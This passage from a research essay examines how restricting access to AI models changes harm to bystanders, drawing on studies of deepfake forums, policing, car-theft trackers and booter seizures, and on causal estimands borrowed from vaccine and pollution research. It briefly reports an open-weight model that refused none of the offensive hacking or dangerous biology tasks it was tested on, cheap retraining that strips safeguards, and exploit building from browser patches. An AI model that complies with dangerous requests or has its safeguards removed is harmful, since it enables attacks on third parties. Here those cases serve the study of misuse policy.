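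Displaced harm can also be spread too thinly to notice. If the 150 cases were spread evenly across ten cities the size of B, each would have 15 more, a rise from 10 to 10.15 per 1,000. Comparing A with any one of them would give an estimate of 315, close to the true fall in A, but the net benefit would still be 150.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic, and requires platforms to remove them on request. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, blaming a service provider that had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as one compound event and cannot separate their effects.

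Their data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the event. One of their three forums is the adult requests board of 4chan, an anonymous message board. They leave the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each deepfake section, they build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that closely tracked the deepfake section before the event. The estimated effect is the average weekly gap between the deepfake section and its control after the event.

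| Section | What the study counts | Average weekly gap | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
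| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

To get the p-values, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis on each ordinary section as if the event had targeted it, then ranked the deepfake section's result among theirs. The deepfake section came first in five of the seven tests. On 4chan it ranked first of only ten sections, which would happen by luck one time in ten. The gaps are large, roughly half of an average week's posts in Website A's deepfake section, a third on the 4chan board and a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" section.

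The 4chan figure comes closest to measuring demand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened a thread, 86.1% asked someone to make a synthetic sexual image of a real person. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

On Website A, posts in the deepfake section began to rise relative to its control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Posters may have been anticipating the law or reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which set a compliance deadline of 16 March for many websites. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to that deadline, the gap barely changed, at 762.7 posts a week, which they read as a sign that the result is robust. But the gap would also have stayed about the same if something else, such as better image generators, had started the growth in March and the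 events of April and May had added nothing.

People who upload material to Website B choose their own tags. Some may have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to "AI-generated", as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge, so part of the rise may be relabelling. The "AI-generated" tag also covers anything made with AI, including images of people who don't exist. An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so the "after" period began while every board was still recovering.

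The comparison may also repeat the two-city error, because the law could have affected the control group. The Take It Down Act covers real images as well as fakes, and Website B's ordinary sections, which serve as the control, include "Voyeur" and "Upskirt". If the law scared off some people who post there, posting in the control sections would fall and the deepfake section would seem to have grown by comparison.

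The growth that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found doesn't establish their conclusion that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms. It could have come from MrDeepfakes users who moved, from newcomers, or from regulars who posted more, and they did not follow individual users from one site to another. Their figures suggest that most of the growth came from elsewhere. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and the gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months, but it would have had to be far busier to supply growth on this scale.

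To measure displacement, a researcher would need to know how much activity the closed site lost and how many of its users moved elsewhere. The study does show that deepfake posting on these three forums did not visibly fall, but total deepfake activity could still have risen or fallen.

### When crime moved and when it did not

Criminologists have better data on whether harm prevented in one place moves elsewhere. Many police forces concentrate patrols on the streets with the most crime, and reviews of the US evidence conclude that nearby streets tend to become safer too. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) doubted this conclusion in *Place-based interventions at scale*, because the median study had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each group, too few to detect small changes nearby. The evidence was also mixed, with one broad review of 102 interventions finding signs of benefits spreading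 in a quarter of them and of crime moving in another quarter.

They ran a far larger experiment in Bogotá, using 1,919 street segments with crime problems. They randomly chose 756 for extra policing, which raised patrol time from 92 to about 169 minutes a day for eight months. They also randomly chose 201 for better lighting and cleaning, and some segments got both. To avoid the two-city error, they grouped the untreated streets by distance from a treated one, tested whether crime had moved to the nearest, and used only unaffected streets for comparison.

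The best estimate is that the treated streets had about 100 fewer reported crimes and the city as a whole had about 800 more, a rise of 2%. The 90% confidence interval includes zero, so crime may not have risen. But in the journal version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%. The estimated increase on each nearby street was tiny and mattered only because there were tens of thousands of these streets.

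Across the city, reported property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and goes to another, whereas someone who is kept from attacking a person in anger may calm down. If AI-assisted harm follows the same pattern, fraud should move elsewhere more readily than fake images made in a fit of jealousy. The 4chan board makes that difference less likely, since a jealous person can get strangers there to make the image for free.

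Whether crime moves to other victims can depend on what offenders can see, as car theft shows. Lojack is a radio tracker hidden inside a car, and in the United States nothing on the outside showed which cars had one. Thieves therefore faced a higher risk with every car in the area. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell sharply after Lojack arrived, with no appreciable change in other crime. An NBER summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year, and that the people who bought them received less than 10% of the benefit. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after Lojack arrived, though other changes may have contributed.

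In Mexico, Ford fitted the same device to certain models in four states and advertised that it had. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that this cut the theft risk of protected cars by 48%, or 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction had moved to those states and 97 thefts a year were prevented overall. He compared each group of states with its own past, because the states without Lojack had absorbed some of the thefts from the states with it. Comparing the two groups directly would have added the 22 thefts to the 119 instead of subtracting them.

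Most restrictions on AI models resemble the Mexican version, because a criminal who runs into a paywall or a nationality rule knows exactly which model to avoid. Monitoring that he can't detect, followed by bans he can't predict, is closer to the hidden tracker, and might deter him from using any model whose developer could be watching.

The nearest parallel to losing an AI model is losing a "booter", a website that lets unskilled people knock others offline by flooding them with internet traffic, for as little as a few dollars a month. Police in several countries seized 48 booters in December 2022, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name, but they drew 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within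 about six weeks. The paper treats that fall as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. After police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all 11 returned and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

Anyone who measured only visits to the seized services and their replacements would have reported a large and lasting success, even though victims had about six weeks of relief.

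The study also has evidence that switching takes effort. Only a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another seized one, and the big surviving services did not take over the closed ones' customers. Smaller new services accounted for the recovery. Fear may also have kept some people away. Police had set up fake booters to warn users, and Vu and colleagues found that members of a hacking forum worried more about arrest than they had five years earlier. Some operators also quit.

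### How far behind the substitutes are

How long a restriction on a leading AI model protects people depends on when an equally capable substitute appears. The most important substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

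Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the leading models in hacking than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*), while its May estimate for general ability was four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a hacking gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi's weights became public in November, so the public had to wait about five months for a comparable model. Neither model could complete the hardest network, and Anthropic already has stronger models.

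People who want to make fake sexual images hardly have to wait for a substitute, because the job doesn't need a leading model. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected posts from 4chan and Reddit between June and November 2025. On 4chan they found 156 small add-on files, each of which adapts an open image model to depict one of 141 female celebrities. Training such a file can take as few as 20 pictures. On Reddit they found links to 54 commercial "nudify" apps, which need no technical skill.

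The delay before restricted users can switch to another model affects what a study will find. Suppose a restriction prevents harm to 300 people a month until an equivalent open-weight model appears after five months, and to 50 a month from then on. Over a year it prevents harm to 1,850 people, an average of 154 a month, which is about half the earlier rate and three times the later one.

### Does restricting one model matter if others exist?

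Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that once many developers' models have a dangerous ability, restricting access to one of them hardly reduces overall misuse. They add that attackers can cheaply retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. In June, Uren (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

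In Epoch AI's work on Firefox, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that budget has less need for Mythos.

Substitutes may also be less safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. A restriction that moves a user from a closely monitored model to one like this could increase the harm to bystanders.

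The case for restrictions rests on time and effort. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when a dangerous ability will be available without a developer's protections. Uren was early on this point, since the public had no match for Mythos 5 until November. Five months is long enough for a well-run company to fix many of its known flaws, but it doesn't help organisations that never install updates.

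Restricted users won't necessarily switch to a substitute just because one exists. Zhuo and colleagues assume a technically skilled attacker who wants money, and he would probably switch, but many other people wouldn't know how. In the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users who taught others were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Some of those newcomers might have learned anyway, but installing an open model seems to be a real obstacle for many. Someone who impulsively asks a chatbot for a fake picture of a classmate may give up if the alternative takes an evening to set up, or may find one of the 54 apps instead.

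Restrictions that look useless alone can matter jointly. If Ben could use either of two models, restricting one may only make him switch to the other, but restricting both could prevent the harm, as with Ben and Carl's access. A rule can cover all new products at once, as when the EU required engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key, in all new cars from 1998. In the Netherlands this halved the risk of car theft on average, according to van Ours and Vollaard, even after they allowed for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. The supply of unprotected cars shrank every year as old ones were scrapped. Open-weight models do not wear out, and nobody can recall them, so a rule that covers every new model would still leave criminals with the best one already released.

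## Choosing which effect to estimate

A government that wants to lift a restriction needs to know how much harm would return, while one that wants to extend it to more users needs to know how much more harm that would prevent. The two amounts can differ widely, because restricting the last few users may prevent far more harm than restricting the first few, or far less. Vaccine researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

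### Four effects of a vaccine

*Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a distinction Sir Ronald Ross made in 1916 between events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected and events whose frequency does not. Infections, unlike broken legs, depend on earlier cases. A vaccine that prevents one infection can therefore also protect unvaccinated people.

In 2008, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave the standard definitions of a vaccine's effects. They imagined many groups of people, with contact within groups but not between them. If a share α of a group gets the vaccine, *Ȳ*(1; α) is the average risk of illness for a vaccinated person in the group, *Ȳ*(0; α) is the average risk for an unvaccinated person, and *Ȳ*(α) is the average risk over everyone.

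As an invented example, suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people fall ill in a group where no one is vaccinated (α = 0). In a group where half the people are vaccinated (α′ = 0.5), 20 in 1,000 vaccinated people and 70 in 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill, an average of 45 in 1,000 across the group.

| Effect | Formula | Who is compared with whom | Cases prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *Ȳ*(0; α′) − *Ȳ*(1; α′) | Unvaccinated and vaccinated people in the same group | 70 − 20 = 50 |
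| Indirect | *Ȳ*(0; α) − *Ȳ*(0; α′) | Unvaccinated people in the two groups | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Total | *Ȳ*(0; α) − *Ȳ*(1; α′) | Unvaccinated people in the low-coverage group and vaccinated people in the other | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Overall | *Ȳ*(α) − *Ȳ*(α′) | Everyone in the two groups | 100 − 45 = 55 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is the average of the total effect on the vaccinated half and the indirect effect on the unvaccinated half: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55.

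The 95% efficacy reported for the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine is a direct effect, expressed as a ratio. The trial recorded 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, over nearly the same total follow-up time. The trial could not measure how many unvaccinated people the vaccine protected, because both groups lived among the same public.

Measuring an indirect or overall effect requires at least two groups that do not mix and that differ in coverage. During the pandemic, many researchers had data from only one country at one level of coverage. They multiplied the direct effect by the number of vaccinated people and often called the result a lower bound on the deaths averted, assuming that indirect protection could only add to it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated epidemic to show that this assumption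 fails if the virus becomes more transmissible or more deadly over time. People who escape infection early can then catch the virus later, when it is worse, so the indirect effect can be negative.

A developer may make a similar mistake with the account comparison by presenting its result as a cautious estimate, even though it is usually too high.

### The same effects for bystanders

Bystanders have no access to lose, so *Ȳ*(1; α) is undefined for them. The direct and total effects both use that term, so they are undefined too. The indirect effect is still defined because it compares untreated people under two levels of coverage. Since bystanders are never treated, this comparison includes all of them, and the indirect and overall effects are equal.

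In the city fraud example, where victims were users themselves, all four effects exist. Per 10,000 residents, the direct effect is 25 − 25 = 0, and the other three are all 40 − 25 = 15. The researcher who found nothing had correctly estimated the direct effect but should have estimated one of the others.

Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, give a formula that shows what is left for a bystander. Any person's outcome splits into three parts,

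*Y*(*z*, *e*) = *A*(*z*) + *B*(*e*) + *z* × *C*(*e*),

where *z* is the person's own treatment and *e* summarises everyone else's. *A* depends only on her own treatment and *B* only on other people's, while *C* captures how far the two strengthen or weaken each other. With no treatment of her own, a bystander has a constant *A* and no *C*. Only *B* can change, and the whole task is to learn how it changes with the restrictions on users.

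Let μ(*c*) be the expected harm per bystander when a rule restricts a share *c* of users, chosen at random. The bystander effect of moving from coverage *c* to coverage *c*′ is

BE(*c*, *c*′) = μ(*c*) − μ(*c*′).

As with vaccines, a positive number means harm prevented. This average covers one stated population of bystanders and ignores harm that moves elsewhere. To include displaced harm, a researcher has to add up the effects of the same rule in every population *k* that the harm could reach, each with *N*ₖ bystanders:

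net effect = Σₖ *N*ₖ × BEₖ.

The sum includes populations where the rule restricts nobody. In the two-city example, the sum is 100,000 × 0.003 − 100,000 × 0.0015, or 150 cases prevented.

Zigler and Papadogeorgou point out that some researchers use "direct" differently in settings with two sets of units. *Causal health impacts of power plant emission controls* (2023) links each outcome unit to one key plant. The direct effect is the change in the unit's outcome when the key plant gets the treatment and the plants upwind stay as they are. The indirect effect is the change in that outcome when treatment changes at the plants upwind and the key plant stays as it is.

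This definition could work for Dana, whose key user is Ben, if it also states whether Carl has access. It doesn't suit mass fraud, where any of thousands of strangers might write to the victim and none is the key user.

### One bystander and four users

Four users might make fake sexual images of Erin. The expected number of images a month depends only on how many of the four have lost access. The numbers are again invented.

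| Users restricted | Expected images of Erin | Prevented by the latest restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

Restricting one of the four users does not change the number of images, because the other three take over his requests. Once the last user is restricted, there are four fewer images a month, because nobody with access is left to ask. Another tool still produces one image a month.

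Suppose the developer has restricted two of the four users, which prevents two images a month. Restricting all four would prevent seven, but an official who doubled the effect of the first two restrictions would expect only four. Scaling up from the last user restricted would produce an even larger error. Restricting that user prevents four images, and multiplying that by four users gives 16, twice as many as there were without any restriction.

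Jia and colleagues distinguish deaths that vaccination has already averted, estimated by comparing current coverage with lower coverage, from deaths that are still avertible, estimated by comparing current coverage with higher coverage. With two users restricted, the rule has averted two images of Erin, and five more are avertible. A policymaker needs the first number to decide whether to lift the rule and the second to decide whether to extend it to everyone.

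### Fixed patterns and averages over a policy

So far the example has fixed how many of Erin's users lose access. A real rule seldom does that. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for every user. The chances that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of Erin's users lose access are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16, so the expected number of images is

μ(0.5) = (1 × 8 + 4 × 8 + 6 × 6 + 4 × 5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 16 = 97 ÷ 16 ≈ 6.06.

Erin's expected harm falls by 1.94 from the original eight, compared with 2 when exactly two users lose access. Fixing the total number of restricted users would not remove this difference. If the developer restricted exactly half of a million users at random, the number restricted among Erin's four would still vary, and her expected harm would still be about 6.06.

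At other levels of coverage the gap is larger.

| Coverage | Images if exactly that share of Erin's users lose access | Images if each user loses access with that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 8 | 7.41 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.06 |
| 75% | 5 | 4.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If each of the four users is restricted independently with 75% probability, there is a 32% chance that all four are restricted, which reduces the number of images to one. This can't happen under a rule that always restricts exactly three of the four, although its coverage is also 75%.

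The fall from 8 to 6 compares two fixed patterns of restriction. Karwa and colleagues call this kind of effect an average causal effect, because it averages over people. An expected causal effect averages over people and also over the patterns that a policy might produce. The difference between coin tosses at 50% and coin tosses at 75%, 6.06 − 4.10 = 1.96 images, is an expected effect. (The fall of 1.94 is a mixture, since it compares an average over patterns with the single pattern in which everybody has access.)

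Ohnishi, Karmakar and Sabbaghi (2023) draw the same distinction under other names in *Degree of Interference*. They give a practical reason to prefer expected effects, since the number of fixed-pattern effects grows quickly with the number of users. Erin's four users already allow 16 patterns, which make 120 pairs to compare.

The choice of effect should depend on the decision being made. A complete shutdown restricts every user, which is a single pattern of restriction, so its effect is a fixed-pattern effect. A government may instead plan to restrict some share of users without knowing which of them a given bystander faces. It then needs an average effect over the patterns that could result.

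### Which effects an experiment can estimate

The choice of effect also determines how much data a study needs. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether each user loses access, and want to know what would happen if everyone lost it. They could look for bystanders who face only users without access. If each bystander faces four users, about one bystander in 16 will qualify. With ten users it is about one in 1,024, and with 20 it is about one in a million. A study of 100,000 bystanders who each face 20 users would probably include no such bystanders.

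Karwa and colleagues prove that a better formula can't avoid this problem when the experiment assigns treatment without regard to who is linked to whom and the analysis assumes nothing about how harm changes with coverage. Under those conditions, any method that is right on average can need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of people whose treatment affects each outcome. One of their simulated networks had 3,000 people with up to 222 links each. In 10,000 runs of the experiment, 162 of these people effectively never had the treatment while all their contacts went without it.

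Effects averaged over the experiment's own policy take far fewer people to estimate, because every person's outcome counts towards the average. The required sample can grow polynomially with the number of links. For the expected indirect effect on a network without tight clusters, Karwa and colleagues' upper bound on the variance grows with the fourth power of the number of links. By that measure, if twice as many users could reach each bystander, a study would need about 16 times as many bystanders. By comparison, going from 10 users to 20 makes the all-restricted pattern 1,024 times rarer.

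The paper mentions settings with separate treated and outcome units only briefly, in an appendix. Its argument about rare patterns should still apply to bystanders, because it depends on how many people's treatment affects one outcome, not on whether those people have outcomes of their own.

Averaging over a policy helps only if the experiment resembles that policy. If 20 users can reach a given bystander, a random rule with 90% coverage would cover all of them about 12% of the time, while assignment by coin toss almost never would. A coin-toss experiment therefore provides little information about the effect of 90% coverage, even though that effect is also an expected effect. Averaging also fails if every fraudster can reach every bystander. All bystanders then face the same users, so the whole population counts as one observation, however large it is. Researchers then need several communities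 that do not affect one another.

Karwa and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate fixed-pattern effects. Researchers can design the experiment so that everyone who affects a given person gets the same treatment, which makes the extreme patterns common. Or they can assume that the relationship between coverage and harm has a certain shape, such as a straight line, and use it to estimate harm under the patterns they never saw. The official who predicted that a full restriction would prevent four images of Erin had assumed a straight line.

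#### Small extensions

A researcher can use a single experiment to estimate the effect of slightly widening a rule. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) proves that, when each person is treated independently at random, the average direct and indirect effects add up to the effect of a policy change, defined as the rate at which the average outcome changes as the probability of treatment rises. Treatment has no direct effect on bystanders, so for them this rate equals the indirect effect.

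For Erin at 50% coverage, take any one of her users. The other three have a 1, 3, 3 and 1 in 8 chance of including 0, 1, 2 or 3 restricted users, and in those cases restricting him as well prevents 0, 2, 1 or 4 images. Multiplying the average by four users gives

slope = 4 × (1 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 8 = 6.5.

Each additional percentage point of coverage therefore prevents about 0.065 images. This slope predicts that extending coverage from 50% to 60% would prevent 0.65 images, close to the true 0.70. It predicts that extending coverage to everyone would prevent 3.25, but the true figure is 5.06.

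### Rules aimed at high-risk users

Developers vet customers and ban accounts because some users are more dangerous than others. Restricting users at random makes for a good experiment, but the result can be badly misleading about the effect of vetting, as the earlier example of attackers and defenders shows. When everyone had the model, 30 attacks a month succeeded, and shutting out only the attackers reduced that to 18. If a researcher instead restricts a random half of the attackers and a random half of the defenders, the attackers make 80 attempts, the defenders stop 55% of them on average, and 36 succeed. The experiment would correctly find that random restriction adds six successful attacks a month, even though the vetting rule the government is considering would prevent 12.

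A targeting rule *r* gives each user *i* a probability *r*(*x*ᵢ) of losing access, where *x*ᵢ is whatever the developer knows about him, such as his employer or his past requests. Write μ(*r*) for the expected harm per bystander under the rule. The effect of replacing an existing rule *r*₀ with *r* is then

*T*(*r*₀, *r*) = μ(*r*₀) − μ(*r*).

Random coverage is the special case in which *r*(*x*) is the same for everyone. If a targeting rule restricts a share *c* of users overall, its effect compared with no restriction splits into two parts:

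μ(0) − μ(*r*) = [μ(0) − μ(*c*)] + [μ(*c*) − μ(*r*)].

The left-hand bracket is the benefit of restricting that many users at random, and the right-hand bracket is the additional benefit of choosing them well.

In the earlier fraud example, fraudsters hold 100 of the 10,000 accounts, and each cheats ten people a month with the model or four without it. Restricting 100 accounts at random would catch one fraudster on average and spare six people a month. If the developer's screening instead picked out 100 accounts, 60 of them held by fraudsters, restricting those would spare 360 people a month, provided nobody borrowed access. Both policies restrict 1% of accounts, so the difference of 354 people comes from choosing the right accounts. Restricting all 10,000 accounts would spare 600.

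A second round of 100 bans couldn't prevent as much harm as the first, because only 40 fraudsters still have accounts and banning them can spare at most 240 more people. Later bans prevent less harm here because good screening finds the most dangerous users first, whereas in Erin's case the last restriction prevented the most. Extending a real restriction can have both effects, since borrowing access also becomes harder as fewer people have it. The average benefit per banned account so far is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of the next ban, and could be too high or too low.

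In *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, Xu and Forastiere (2026) define effects for cases where people have different chances of treatment. In a social network, they give one probability of treatment to the people at a chosen distance from a person and another to the rest of her group, then vary the first while holding the second fixed. The same method would suit restrictions if researchers grouped users by risk instead of distance. The screening in the fraud example restricts 60% of fraudsters and 0.4% of everyone else (40 of 9,900). Raising the 60% to 80% while keeping the 0.4% fixed would spare another 120 people, which is the value of better detection. Raising only the 0.4% would measure the harm from false alarms, which could be considerable if they shut out security teams.

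Other information can be a better guide to a user's risk than his own record. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) measures how much one person's treatment changes other people's outcomes, given that person's characteristics and a stated policy for treating everyone else. It applies the method to a trial in rural China, where information sessions for some rice farmers affected whether other farmers bought weather insurance.

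This gives Ben and Carl each a score, which is the average number of images of Dana that restricting him would prevent. Restricting Ben prevents one image if Carl has access and four if he doesn't, so if a coin toss decides Carl's access, Ben's score is 2.5. Restricting Carl prevents no images if Ben has access and three if he doesn't, so if a coin toss decides Ben's access, Carl's score is 1.5. Screening based on past misuse might rate Carl as harmless, because he would make images only if someone asked him. The scores also depend on the policy. If Ben is certain to keep access, Carl's score is zero.

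The definition of the effect should use the rule that the developer will actually apply and allow for users' reactions. The US order of June 2026 formally restricted foreign nationals, but in practice it restricted every customer, which has a different effect. Fraudsters may also learn what the screening looks for and change their behaviour, so that they hold, for example, 60 of every 100 flagged accounts this month but only 30 next month. A study that calculated the effect of screening from last month's risk scores would miss this change.

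### Matching the effect to the decision

Lifting a restriction may not undo the effect of imposing it. Some users will have installed an open-weight model in the meantime and may never come back, and others will have lost interest. The effect of lifting the restriction is therefore the difference between future harm if it ends today and future harm if it stays. Harm before the restriction began may be a poor estimate of harm after it ends. The figure for lifting the restriction in the table below assumes that harm would return to its old level.

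The figures for Erin start from random coverage of 50%. Each effect in the table also has a net version, which a government needs if it cares about people outside the study population.

| Policy question | Effect to estimate | Worked figure | Tempting but wrong substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we restrict slightly more users? | Slope of μ at current coverage | 0.065 images of Erin prevented per percentage point | The average benefit per user restricted so far |
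| Should we extend coverage from 50% to 75%? | BE(0.5, 0.75) | 1.96 images prevented | The slope at 50%, which predicts 1.63 |
| Should we lift the restriction? | BE(0, 0.5), if harm would return to its old level | 1.94 more images | The benefit of extending the rule |
| Should we target high-risk users? | *T*(*r*₀, *r*) = μ(*r*₀) − μ(*r*) | 360 fraud victims spared by 100 well-chosen bans | The effect of restricting the same number at random, which spares 6 |
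| Should we restrict everyone? | BE(0.5, 1) | 5.06 images prevented | The benefit of the first 50%, which predicts 1.94 |

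## Linking users to the bystanders they can affect

The figures for Erin depend on the researcher knowing which four users might make images of her. Nobody has such a list for real bystanders, so a researcher has to allow for any of a model's *n* users affecting any bystander. There are then 2ⁿ possible patterns of restriction again, and only one is observed. Collecting data on more bystanders doesn't help, because they all lived under the same pattern. The researcher has to assume something about which users can affect which bystanders, and how strongly.

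### Smoke, wind and hospital admissions

Pollution researchers have gone furthest in solving the same problem. Zigler and Papadogeorgou studied 473 power plants, whose emission controls could be combined in too many ways to consider individually (the number has 143 digits). They therefore sorted the plants into 50 geographic clusters, attached each zip code to one cluster, and assumed that smoke from one cluster did not harm people in another. On that assumption, they estimated that where the closest plant has no nitrogen oxide controls, raising the share of the cluster's other plants with them from 10% to 46% would prevent about 56 hospital admissions per zip code (95% confidence interval 26 to 87). They acknowledged that the clusters were a considerable simplification, since smoke crosses cluster boundaries.

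In *Bipartite Interference and Air Pollution Transport*, Zigler, Forastiere and Mealli (2020) replaced the clusters with a model of the wind. They studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-burning plants. Of 472 plants, 106 had a scrubber for at least half of 2005. The outcome was hospital admissions for ischaemic heart disease among 22.6 million older people in 23,675 zip codes.

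The wind model simulates hundreds of thousands of releases of air from the plants' smokestacks, tracks each one using historical wind data, and counts how often air from each plant reached each zip code during the year. The result is a table with a row for every zip code and a column for every plant. Each entry measures how strongly that plant affects that zip code.

Zigler and colleagues condensed each row into two numbers. The first indicated whether the most influential plant had a scrubber. The second, which they called the "upwind" treatment, was a weighted sum of the scrubbers at all the other plants. They assumed that a zip code's admissions depend only on these two numbers, regardless of which plants contributed to them.

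A scrubber on a zip code's most influential plant prevented an estimated 8 admissions per 10,000 people a year, but the interval runs from 19 fewer admissions to 3.5 more. Upwind scrubbers prevented an estimated 15 (6 to 24) where the most influential plant had no scrubber, and 29 (9 to 50) where it had one. A study that linked each zip code only to its most influential plant could therefore have missed most of the benefit.

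Plant owners chose where to install scrubbers, and the zip codes with and without them still differed after statistical adjustment, so the health estimates should be treated with caution. As a check, Zigler and colleagues applied the same method to fine-particle pollution, which scrubbers should reduce, and found that scrubbers at both kinds of plant clearly reduced it.

Even a map based on physics is uncertain. *Causal health impacts of power plant emission controls* estimated the wind's effect from pollution and weather data, and included the uncertainty about the links in its final result. It examined 81 plants and two outcomes in Texas in 2016: children's emergency visits for asthma and deaths among older people. It found some evidence that scrubbers helped, but the results were largely inconclusive after accounting for uncertainty about the links. *Average versus expected causal effects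 under interference* recommends accounting for this uncertainty whenever researchers learn a network from data.

### What could play the wind's part for AI

A substitute for the wind model would have to identify which users can affect which bystanders. Ideally, those links would stay the same when access changes. Zigler and colleagues rely on scrubbers not changing where the wind blows, but users who lose access to an AI model may change whom they harm and how.

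**A contact network could help link users to the people they might target with image abuse and harassment.** Requests on 4chan suggest that people often want fake images of someone they know, so a record of who knows whom should identify many of the people likely to want fake images of a given woman. Social networks hold friend and follower lists, messaging companies may hold phone contacts, and schools hold class lists. Most AI developers have none of these and would have to match their accounts with another company's, which raises privacy problems. Grok is an exception because it runs inside X.

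The network's main weakness is that the person who wants an image may not be the one who makes it. If a classmate posts a request on 4chan and a stranger fulfils it, the network correctly links the victim to the classmate, but the image depended on the stranger's access to the model.

For fraud, users could be linked to bystanders by **territory or language community**. The link could be the share of a user's messages that go to people in the bystander's country or are in the bystander's language. A developer can see the language of the text its model writes and, less reliably, where its users are. Banks, phone companies and police forces know where victims live and could share monthly counts by area instead of names, so this is probably the easiest of the three maps to build.

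Because language models can translate, a fraudster who speaks only Portuguese can use one to cheat people in Japan. If he loses access, he may go back to cheating people in Portugal and Brazil. The restriction would then change which bystanders he can affect, and could increase fraud against people who share his language.

For intrusions, a software dependency graph can help link users to the bystanders they could affect. Most programs include code that other people wrote, and the graph records which programs rely on which components. A flaw in one widely used component can expose thousands of organisations. Public registries list the dependencies of many open-source packages, but to find out what a particular hospital runs, a researcher would need the hospital's own inventory and its suppliers' lists of components, which are often private.

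This graph links software to bystanders, but not users to software. Anyone can download open-source code and look for flaws in it, so without other information every intruder is linked to every component. Model developers' logs could provide some of this information by showing which software users ask the model to examine. The graph is more informative about defenders, because a security team usually works on known products. When Mozilla's team repairs Firefox, the graph shows which other products contain the same code and need the repair.

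### From many links to one number

An exposure mapping is a rule that condenses all users' restrictions into the part that matters for one bystander. A simple version adds up the link weights of the users who still have access. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from user *i* to bystander *j*, and *a*ᵢ = 1 again means that user *i* has lost access, then

*E*ⱼ(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ).

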